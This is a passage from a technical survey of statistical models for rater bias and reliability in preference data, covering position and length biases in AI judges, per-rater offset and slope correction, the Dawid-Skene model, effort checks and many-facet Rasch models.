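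*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this form to AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. It includes terms for position, length and whether an answer comes from the judge's own family of models. The researchers tested it on 65,208 judgements from four datasets. Adding the position term reduced the prediction loss on held-out data by 14–23%, more than either of the other two terms. One judge chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when shown the same pair in both orders.

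Leaving out the position term also distorts the slope on quality. If one answer is better by 1, a judge with a slope of 1 and a position term of 3 picks it with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, from which a model with no position term would estimate a slope of about 0.2. Showing every pair in both orders therefore removes the advantage of the first position, but the judge still looks insensitive to quality. Liu and colleagues prove that, for answers of nearly equal quality, the slope shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. On held-out data, this formula closely matched the shrinkage in 15 judges.

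People seem to have much weaker position preferences than these judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters favoured the second answer by 5.1%, and this may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. If D is 0.05, the slope shrinks by only 0.25%. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and raters were consistent over 90% of the time on average, though that average can include a few raters who almost always choose the same side.

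Earlier work on crowdsourcing treated such raters differently. CrowdBT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, gives each rater a single probability of reporting the better item. A rater who always clicks on the left gets a probability near 0.5, so that rater's answers add almost nothing to the ranking. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume instead that a rater sometimes judges by quality and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features of the task. In their tests on real data, this gave more accurate rankings than the earlier models.

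The method is designed for features known to be irrelevant. Position is irrelevant because the developer chooses the order and can randomise it, so any lasting preference for one side is an error whatever the target is. Length and caution are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant.

#### Length and caution

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated slopes for 12 features of the answers in PRISM. They compared answers to the same prompt and gave each conversation its own constant, which removes the rater's offset for the reason above. An answer longer by one standard deviation scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and the model that wrote it. A similar increase in refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference on average. Length had this effect even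 though the PRISM team had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from affecting preferences.

Raters also differed in these slopes. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each rater spreads scores, the average length slope was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across raters. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 9% of raters prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. Raters who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight.

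But the data were too sparse to show which raters these were. Chen and colleagues split each rater's conversations in half at random and estimated the slopes separately in each half. Across the 12 features, the correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged only 0.02. Simulations with real differences of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations, so the differences may still be real. With a median of six conversations per rater, a developer can estimate how much raters vary but cannot reliably estimate one rater's slope.

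Personal slopes did not help predict choices either. Unlike offsets, slopes on features can reverse the order of two answers, so they could have raised accuracy on held-out pairs. Adding them changed accuracy by −0.02 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A better model of the average rater, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

AI judges also differ in how much they favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human raters did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less.

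#### The undetermined constant returns

Offsets cancel in a comparison, but a bias that all raters share does not. Take any constant k, add k × length to every answer's reward, and subtract k a_j from each rater's length slope. The model's predictions stay the same, because

a_j r + l_j × length = a_j (r + k × length) + (l_j − k a_j) × length.

If each answer has its own reward, pairwise choices cannot show whether longer answers are better or all the raters share a bias towards length. As with house effects, we can learn from the data that one rater likes length more than another, but not which of them is unbiased. If the model also shrinks length slopes towards zero, it will tend to count the average rater's taste for length as quality.

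The same problem has affected public rankings of language models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users compare anonymous answers, discusses earlier work on a similar site, LMArena. In that work, adding length and formatting to the ranking model changed the ranking but could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two families of models and one judge from each. If both judges choose each model half the time, the two models may be equally good, or one may be better but marked down by its own family's judge, while the other judge favours its own family. A judge from a third family would distinguish these cases, but only because the statistical model assumes that such a judge favours neither family. In human feedback, a rater known to be indifferent to length could serve the same purpose, if a developer could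 find one.

### When offsets still matter

Offsets matter whenever a developer compares scores from different raters. Suppose a lenient rater adds 10 points and a harsh one subtracts 10. If the lenient rater scores an answer worth 60 and the harsh rater scores one worth 70, the recorded scores are 70 and 60. A developer who converts these scores into a pairwise choice will record a win for the worse answer.

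Raj estimates that rater offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points (a variance of 115.7). The difference between two randomly chosen raters' offsets therefore has a standard deviation of about 15 points, enough to reverse many comparisons.

Developers can also fit a reward model to the scores themselves. If they assign answers to raters at random, offsets only add noise to the training values. But if harsh raters judge one model's answers more often, the reward model may learn to mark down that model's style. A fixed cut-off has a similar weakness. If a rule discards every answer scored below 30, whether an answer is kept depends partly on who scored it.

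If a developer trains on the size of the gap between two scores from the same rater, the rater's offset cancels but the slope does not. Raters who spread their scores widely will then have more influence than those who keep them close together.

### PEBS

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), estimates both offsets and slopes from scores. It has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on all raters' preferences. Raj used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 26,876 pairs from PRISM.
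2. For each rater, fit the line score = a_j × reward + b_j to that rater's scores.
3. Shrink each rater's slope and offset towards the averages for all raters, using partial pooling.

The second step uses the reward in place of quality, which puts raters who never saw the same answer on a common scale. The third step uses separate weights for the slope and the offset. The sampling variance of a slope is s²/(n × variance of the rewards), so a rater who saw only answers with similar rewards gets a slope close to the average.

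#### What the offsets contribute

To find the source of the gain on PRISM, Raj tested the offsets and slopes separately and tried stricter ways of choosing the held-out scores. The table compares each version with one common line for all 1,394 raters.

| Method | Held-out scores | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| PEBS | random | 8.58% |
| Offsets only | random | 7.46% |
| Slopes only | random | 0.74% |
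| PEBS | each rater's latest scores | 7.55% |
| PEBS | whole conversations | 5.88% |
| Offsets only | whole conversations | 4.70% |

Most of the gain came from the offsets. That gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers, because a rater's usual level helps predict their next score. But a rater's offset cancels when they compare two answers, so most of what PEBS learns on PRISM is irrelevant to pairwise choices.

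The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Scores from one conversation are given for the same prompt at about the same time, and a random split lets PEBS learn from some of them while predicting the others. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how well PEBS would predict a rater's scores on a new prompt.

PEBS also reduced error by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, but only when it corrected both offsets and slopes. Correcting either one alone increased the error. Offsets may therefore not dominate in other tasks as they do in PRISM.

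#### Why pair accuracy did not change

PEBS and the common line both ordered 68.34% of the test pairs correctly. Raj proves that a rater's scores stay in the same order if that rater's slope is positive. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which would reverse that rater's order, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

The Bradley-Terry loss can change, because it depends on the size of a difference in reward as well as its sign. It improved by 5.7% on average, but a minority of raters accounted for the gain and the typical pair hardly changed. Raj argues that the size of rewards also matters in reinforcement learning. In one training run, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while the PEBS reward did not.

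#### Where PEBS fails

Raj derived a formula that uses a short pilot to forecast how much PEBS will reduce error. On four datasets of continuous scores, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual reduction. On MultiPref, where raters express graded preferences on a five-point scale, the formula forecast a reduction of 17.96%, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. Raj attributes the failure to the method's assumption that scores follow normal distributions, which five ordered categories do not satisfy. A model built for ordered categories might do better, but the only test on graded comparisons showed almost no improvement.

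PEBS also failed with some reward models. Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores each answer on five attributes. The dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated the attributes as five raters. When Raj trained reward models to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence scores by 42% with Phi-3-medium as the base model, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive. The predictions of the two failing models clustered around one or two values, which leaves little variation for fitting a line, though Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. When Raj trained the models on verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by about 42% or 43% for all four.

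Because attributes are not people, these failures are better evidence about the method's stability than about human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one from the Llama family. A developer would still need to check PEBS on held-out scores before using it with a new reward model.

New raters are another difficulty, because PEBS beats the common line only once a rater has given about five ratings. Demographic traits such as age and education, which pollsters use to weight samples, are a poor substitute for a rater's own record, at least in PRISM. Raj compared the fitted offsets and slopes with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Chen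 and colleagues found that adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.55 percentage points.

### Relabelling and retraining

In a separate experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the PEBS reward and trained new language models on the new labels. The training used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the winning answers without fitting a separate reward model. On raters left out of the training, pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

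The proof that accuracy cannot change does not apply here, because both the training labels and the trained model are different. But the proof makes it harder to say what caused the gain. If the rewards for both answers in a pair are adjusted using the same line with a positive slope, the PEBS reward picks the same winner as the uncorrected reward. So the new labels may have helped by replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's predictions, and the correction for individual raters may have added nothing. Relabelling the pairs with the uncorrected reward and retraining would help distinguish between the two explanations.

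### Predicting a score and correcting it

PEBS uses a rater's offset and slope to predict what that rater will say:

predicted score = a_j × reward + b_j

A house-effect correction starts from what the rater said and removes the offset:

corrected score = score − b_j

Suppose most raters would score an answer 68, and a rater with an offset of −18 scores it 50. A good prediction of this rater's score is 50, but the corrected score is 68, which is what an average rater would have given.

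To put raters with different slopes on one scale, a developer would also have to divide each corrected score by the rater's slope, a_j, which can magnify random error. With a slope of 0.2, an error of 10 points becomes 50 on the reward scale. Predicting a rater's score from the reward avoids this problem because it multiplies by the slope.

Raj's results concern prediction, and an offset is equally useful for prediction whether it comes from a rater's habits or opinions. The success of PEBS on PRISM shows that offsets persist from one rating to the next, but that is not a reason to subtract them.

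Subtraction could even make the scores less accurate, because PRISM raters chose their own prompts. If a rater asks about a subject that the models handle badly, and the reward model doesn't detect the poor answers, the rater's low scores will lower their estimated offset. The lower offset helps PEBS predict the rater's next score on the same subject, but a developer who subtracts it will raise the scores of answers that really were worse.

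## The Dawid-Skene model and the assumption of one true answer

A house-effect model measures how far a rater's scores differ from other raters' scores, but not whose scores are correct. For many tasks, a developer would rather know how often each rater gives the correct answer, so that they can give more weight to better raters. The standard model for this comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate doctors' error rates when nobody knew the correct entry for a patient's record. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the original data, in which five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale.

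The model makes three assumptions. Every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each response for each true label. A rater looking for hateful comments might catch 80% of them, for example, but also flag 10% of harmless ones. Finally, given the true label, the raters' errors are independent of each other.

Let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and let θ_j,k,l be the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. If rater j's vote on item i is y_ij, then

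P(all votes on item i) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j,k,y_ij.

The product over raters comes from the independence assumption, and the sum over labels accounts for the true label being unknown. Multiplying this probability over all items gives the likelihood of the dataset.

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable labels. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the labels and then alternates between the two calculations:

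- **Maximisation:** treat the current label probabilities as fractional counts. The estimate of θ_j,k,l is the share of rater j's items of true label k on which the rater answered l, and π_k is the average probability of label k.
- **Expectation:** hold the error rates fixed and compute the probability of each label for each item. For label k, this is π_k × Π_j θ_j,k,y_ij divided by the sum of the same quantity over all labels.

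Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may settle on a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

### One round by hand

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara check whether five medical claims are true (T) or false (F). A claim's share of T votes serves as a first guess at the probability that it is true.

| Claim | Ann | Ben | Cara | First guess | After one round |
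|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | T | T | F | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | F | F | T | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | F | F | F | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | T | F | T | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The first guesses add up to 2.67, so the five claims count as 2.67 true claims and 2.33 false ones. Ann voted T on claims 1, 2 and 5, which count as 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33 true claims. Her estimated accuracy on true claims is therefore 2.33/2.67, or 0.875. The same calculation gives her 0.71 on false claims. Ben gets 0.625 on true claims and 0.86 on false ones, and Cara gets 0.75 and 0.57.

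These numbers now give new probabilities for the claims. For claim 2, where the votes were T, T and F, the two possibilities are

true: 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.073

false: 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.143 × 0.571 = 0.011

so the probability that the claim is true is 0.073/(0.073 + 0.011) = 0.87. Claims 2 and 5 each had two T votes out of three, but claim 2 now looks more likely to be true, because the dissenter was Cara, who has the weakest record.

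With more rounds, Ann's estimated error rate approaches zero, but five claims are far too few to justify that estimate. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by using a prior equivalent to about eight earlier ratings for each true label, 60% of them correct.

### Accuracy as a voting weight

With two labels, A and B, and a rater whose accuracy p is the same for both, the model reduces to a weighted vote. A vote for A has probability p if A is the true label and 1 − p if B is. The vote therefore multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. Because errors are independent, these factors multiply across raters, so their logarithms add:

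ln(odds of A) = ln(π_A/π_B) + (weights of raters who chose A) − (weights of raters who chose B),

where a rater's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Accuracy p | Weight | Effect of a vote for A on the odds of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | multiplies them by 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | divides them by 9 |

Suppose A and B are equally common. If a rater with accuracy 0.9 chooses A and two raters with accuracy 0.6 choose B, the odds of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has a probability of 0.8 despite losing the vote. A rater with accuracy 0.5 has no influence. The model reverses the vote of a rater with accuracy 0.1, so their choosing A counts as strong evidence for B. Reversing the vote makes sense if the rater confused two buttons, but less so if they want something different from an answer.

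With a full error table, the weight also depends on which label the rater chose. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, but the model assigns category 1 a probability of only 0.11. The first two raters often put category 2 items into category 1, while the third rarely mislabels category 1 items. Category 2 is also four times as common as category 1. If the categories were equally common, the probability of category 1 would be 0.34, so the error tables alone would overturn the majority.

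The independence assumption can make these probabilities too extreme. If five raters with accuracy 0.7 all choose A, the odds of A are (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1. But if all five chose A because it was longer, their votes may provide little more evidence than a single vote. Passonneau and Carpenter saw a similar problem when raters labelling names in text tended to miss the same difficult names. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) also found that simulated raters with evenly spread errors gave over-optimistic results, because real raters confuse particular categories with each other.

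### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

It may seem odd that a model can estimate accuracy without knowing any correct answers. The information comes from how often raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with two labels

agreement = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1).

Three raters give three of these equations, enough to solve for three accuracies. Suppose that over many items Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cara 66%, and Ben and Cara 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p_Ann − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, and Ann's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.1. Ben's and Cara's accuracies are then 0.8 and 0.7 in the first case, or 0.2 and 0.3 in the second, which reverses every label we inferred.

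Both solutions fit the votes equally well. Jackman's polls had a similar problem, except that infinitely many solutions fit the data. Most software chooses between the two by assuming that raters usually do better than chance, as in Pullin and colleagues' prior. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) imposes a stricter rule that no rater's vote for a label can count as evidence against it. A few items with known labels could also show which solution is right.

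Even with the right solution, the model's estimates of rater accuracy depend on agreement among raters. If most raters make the same mistake, the one who avoids it will look inaccurate, much as AtlasIntel's final poll of 2026 would have looked biased before the election.

The method also needs several raters to judge the same items. Two raters provide one equation for two unknown accuracies, and a pair of answers with only one vote provides none. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so almost none of its answer pairs have the repeated votes that the Dawid-Skene model needs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) mentions earlier work that handles single votes by jointly estimating rater quality and a model that predicts the label from the item. PEBS uses its reward model in much the same way.

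### What the true label of a preference is

A medical claim is true or false regardless of what raters think. When raters compare two answers, the meaning of "true label" depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure the developer's intention, the true label is the answer the developer would choose after studying both. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a reasonable check in this case, as it is for facts, because the raters should converge on an external standard. Agreement is not a suitable check when raters represent a population, because people with different preferences have no reason to converge.

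*Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead defines the truth for a population as the average probability that its members prefer one answer to the other. If each person has a fixed preference, this is the share who prefer that answer. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair and 60 choose A. The plain average estimates the share at 60%, and more raters would make this estimate more precise. If the Dawid-Skene model gives every rater an accuracy of 0.7, the surplus of 20 votes puts the odds that A is the true label at (0.7/0.3)^20, or about 23 million to one. More raters splitting 60–40 would raise these odds further.

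A pair may also have no true label of either kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. If the raters have no preference, the Dawid-Skene model will still infer a label from their clicks.

#### Why one number per rater is enough

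For a task such as finding hate speech, the model needs separate error rates for each rater on hateful and harmless comments. In a pairwise choice, however, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. If the developer assigns the letters at random and then randomises the order on the screen, A will come first half the time, whether or not it is better. Any preference for the first position then affects both letters equally.

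The rater described earlier chooses the better answer with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.62 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, this rater chooses the better answer with probability 0.72, whether that is A or B, so the four entries in the error table reduce to one accuracy. The true labels are also equally common, so the weighted vote above needs no other numbers.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter recommend a single accuracy whenever the categories have no natural order, as when raters choose between two consumer brands. But the full table would matter if "A" always meant one company's model and "B" another's, because a rater could favour one company. It would also matter if the developer recorded votes by screen position, because the table would then capture a rater's preference for the first answer.

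### Uneven raters and difficult items

Estimating an error table for each rater requires a lot of data, so later versions of the model use partial pooling. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested these and other versions on four language datasets with known labels. On two of them, every method, including a majority vote, did about equally well. The table shows the share of labels that each method got right on the other two.

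| Method | Sentence pairs | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One error table for all raters | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Dawid-Skene with partial pooling | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For the sentence pairs, 164 paid raters judged whether one sentence implied the other. Partial pooling helped slightly, and it helped more in predicting held-out votes, especially on the smallest dataset. There, the ordinary Dawid-Skene model overfitted and predicted worse than a single shared table did.

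Phrase Detectives is an online game in which 294 players classified phrases. The median player labelled 13 phrases and the most active labelled 3,395. Paun and colleagues attribute the poor result for partial pooling to the mix of players. A few skilled players gave most of the labels and many weaker ones gave the rest, but the model assumed a single population and pulled its estimates for both groups towards one average. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with more than one peak for such data. Partial pooling could have the same problem with preference data if raters fall into distinct groups.

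Items also differ in difficulty, which the original model ignores. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter add three numbers for each item, borrowed from educational testing:

P(correct) = g_i + (1 − g_i) / (1 + e^−d_i(α_j − β_i)).

Here α_j is the rater's ability and β_i is the item's difficulty. The discrimination d_i is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and g_i is the chance of guessing correctly. The rater's ability can differ between the two true labels, as in the Dawid-Skene model.

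One study fitted 18 versions of the model to about 4,000 dental X-rays, each rated by the same five dentists, and to a set of sentence pairs. It then simulated new votes from each fitted version and compared them with the real ones. For the X-rays, only three versions reproduced both the number of positive votes per dentist and the number per X-ray, and all three allowed some X-rays to be harder to rate than others. The Dawid-Skene model predicted too many split votes. For the sentence pairs, none of the 18 versions, including those with difficulty, reproduced the number of positive votes per pair.

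Difficulty matters for preferences because many pairs contain two answers that are almost equally good. Even careful raters will split on these pairs, and a model that ignores difficulty has to count some of their choices as wrong.

### Reliability models for preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene model directly to preference data. Raters can vote for either answer or for a tie, so each rater has a three-by-three error table. After running EM, they score each rater's reliability as the average of the three correct-response rates. They drop pairs whose most probable label is a tie and train a language model on the rest by direct preference optimisation.

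Pairs on which reliable raters agree count for more in training. The method measures disagreement by the entropy H of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and gives each pair the weight

½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)),

where λ is a setting. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3–2 vote has 0.51 and an even split has 0.50. No value of λ can bring the weight below 0.5, so disputed pairs keep at least half the influence of unanimous ones.

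Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods on alignment benchmarks. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary of the votes, and say they do not mean to force one objectively correct answer on each pair. But their method still gives a lower reliability estimate to a rater who often departs from that summary, just as if those votes were errors.

They also say that the method does not unfairly penalise raters who judged many ambiguous pairs, but their equations do not support this. If the model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.5, any vote counts as half right and half wrong. A rater who judges many such pairs will therefore look little better than a coin flip, however carefully they work.

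Models that combine rater reliability with the Bradley-Terry formula avoid part of this problem, because they assume that answers with similar scores are hard for everyone to tell apart. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a quality parameter in such a model and fits the model with EM. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* tests several related models, including CrowdBT with an added "virtual annotator" that keeps the reliability estimates stable.

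A single reliability score also assumes that a rater is equally good at everything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this as a limitation of such models. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which collects pairwise judgements about emotion, partly addresses this by estimating a separate reliability for each kind of judgement. Expected reliability under its prior is about 83%, and the paper cautions that the resulting figures are model estimates, not independent measurements of accuracy.

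### Testing and paying for effort

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that each pair has a true label. In its model, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η, which represents the rater's effort, and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater chooses answer A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it. An unusual preference is therefore not an error, and the developer needs to estimate only η.

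The usual way to check effort is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. If the expert chooses A with probability p_e, then

P(rater and expert agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

When both probabilities are 0.6, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. When both are 0.95, the careful rater agrees about 90% of the time. Expert checks therefore show little about how careful a rater is on close pairs.

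Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks a developer would need on four public datasets, using preference models to estimate p where the data did not include it. On three of the datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checks per rater, even for a checker who knew p exactly. They note that a company able to pay experts for that many checks could hire them to do the rating instead.

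They propose showing each rater some pairs twice. A rater makes the same choice both times with probability ½ + ½η(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that a careful rater is unsure enough to guess the second time. This test needs no expert and does not penalise raters for unusual tastes. In their calculations, it needed fewer checks than the expert method over a wide range of conditions.

But repeated pairs measure only the product η(1 − δ). A rater who repeats 75% of choices may be careful half the time, or may always be careful but have no firm preference on half the pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer would repeat every choice without reading either answer.

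The developer can tie pay to the results of these checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Both fall short of what the developer could achieve if it could observe effort directly, but with n checks the shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and like 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half for the bonus and by three-quarters for proportional pay. The bonus does worse because raters who are sure of passing can reduce their effort until they are only just above the threshold.

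Another way to test raters' effort is to mix in golden questions, whose answers are already known. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these answers need to be nearly certain, since even a careful rater can choose wrongly between two responses of similar quality. The questions should also look like the rest of the task, so that raters do not recognize them and try hard only on those.

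To find suitable pairs, they picked those for which a reward model predicted the most lopsided preference. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, after experts have removed any doubtful ones.

They then ran an experiment with 90 raters on the crowdwork site Prolific. Some golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by the reward model, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs.

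Some of that gap may reflect taste as well as effort. Raters do better on both the golden questions and the measure of accuracy when they agree with common preferences, so a careful rater with unusual preferences could do badly on both. Using only very lopsided pairs as golden questions reduces this risk, but a rater's score on them is then weak evidence of how that rater judges a contested pair.

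## Item response models and rater severity

The Dawid-Skene model suits questions with one correct answer, but raters often give scores on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 7 for how well a summary reads. Exam boards have long had the same kind of data. One examiner may give an essay a 3 and another a 4 without either making a factual error. Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, handles such marks by estimating each essay's quality and each examiner's strictness together. One of its most widely used models for raters is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 to extend earlier work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

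### Severity on a scale of log-odds

A facet is anything that affects a score, such as the answer, the rater or the criterion the rater is applying. The model is

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives category k rather than the category below it. On the right, θ_n is the quality of answer n, and δ_i is the difficulty of criterion i, which the literature calls an item. For example, it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on grammar. α_j is the severity of rater j, and the threshold τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching category k from the one below. Thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

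Suppose two raters score an answer from 1 to 4 on a criterion of difficulty 0, with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. The answer has a quality of 1. The lenient rater has a severity of −1, so the log-odds for the three steps are 4, 2 and 0. The harsh rater has a severity of 1, so the log-odds are 2, 0 and −2. These log-odds imply the following probabilities.

| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 | Average score |
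|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.4 |
| Harsh | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

The model corrects for severity by inferring an answer's quality from both its scores and who gave them. If the lenient rater's scores for one answer averaged 3.4, and the harsh rater's scores for another also averaged 3.4, the model would estimate a quality of 1 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

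Severity is a fixed amount of log-odds, so its effect in points depends on the answer. For an answer of quality 4, the lenient rater's average is 3.95 and the harsh rater's is 3.71, a gap of 0.24 points compared with 0.9 for the weaker answer. A house-effect model would add the same number of points to both answers' scores, which could push the better answer above the top of the scale.

Like the poll models, these models leave one constant undetermined, because adding 1 to every answer's quality and every rater's severity changes none of the probabilities. Analysts often set the constant by making the severities average zero. Severity cancels, as offsets do, when a rater compares two answers, so these models are mainly useful for scores.

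### Centrality and slope

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, and some show centrality, the habit of staying near the middle categories. Such a rater has widely spaced thresholds, because an answer must be very good to earn the top score and very bad to earn the lowest. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, describe a model that multiplies the thresholds by a number for each rater, which is above 1 for raters who favour the middle. In two sets of exam essays, they found that centrality was at most moderately correlated with severity and that allowing for it changed the ranking of candidates.

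The basic Rasch model assumes that every rater responds equally strongly to quality. Uto and Ueno drop this assumption in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* and model differences in consistency as well as severity. Such a model gives each rater a slope that multiplies the log-odds. A low slope and a high centrality can produce the same average score, as in this example, where three raters with zero severity judge an excellent answer of quality 3.

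| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| Central (thresholds doubled) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| Low slope (0.25) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 3.2 |

Average scores alone would not distinguish the two raters, but the central rater nearly always gives this answer a 3 or a 4, while the rater with the low slope sometimes gives it a 1.

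Slopes also change how much each rater counts. For a given set of raters and criteria, a Rasch model's estimate of an answer's quality depends only on the total of its scores. With slopes, it depends on a weighted total, in which one point from a rater with a slope of 1 counts as much as four points from a rater with a slope of 0.25. A rater's estimated slope depends largely on agreement with the other raters, so a careful rater with unusual preferences can lose influence, much as in the Dawid-Skene model. The Rasch model avoids this by weighting all raters equally, including those who click at random.

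Weights can also become extreme, because a slope ten times as large makes a rater's scores about 100 times as informative. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) caps the slope at 1 to keep one rater from dominating.

Followers of the Rasch tradition object to slopes on principle. *Rating the Raters* explains that they keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, whereas other statisticians would add parameters until the model fits.

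### Fit and differential rater functioning

Fit statistics measure how far a rater's scores differ from the model's predictions. For each score, the analyst subtracts the model's expected score, divides by the model's standard deviation for that score, and squares the result. If the model is right, these squares average 1. Outfit is their plain average over all of a rater's scores. Infit is a weighted average that gives less weight to scores the model predicts almost with certainty, so a single slip on one of those scores affects infit less than outfit.

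Suppose the harsh rater scores 29 answers like the one in the first table, with the scatter the model predicts, and then mistakenly gives a 1 to the answer of quality 4. That single score raises the rater's outfit from 1 to 2.0 and infit from 1 to 1.5.

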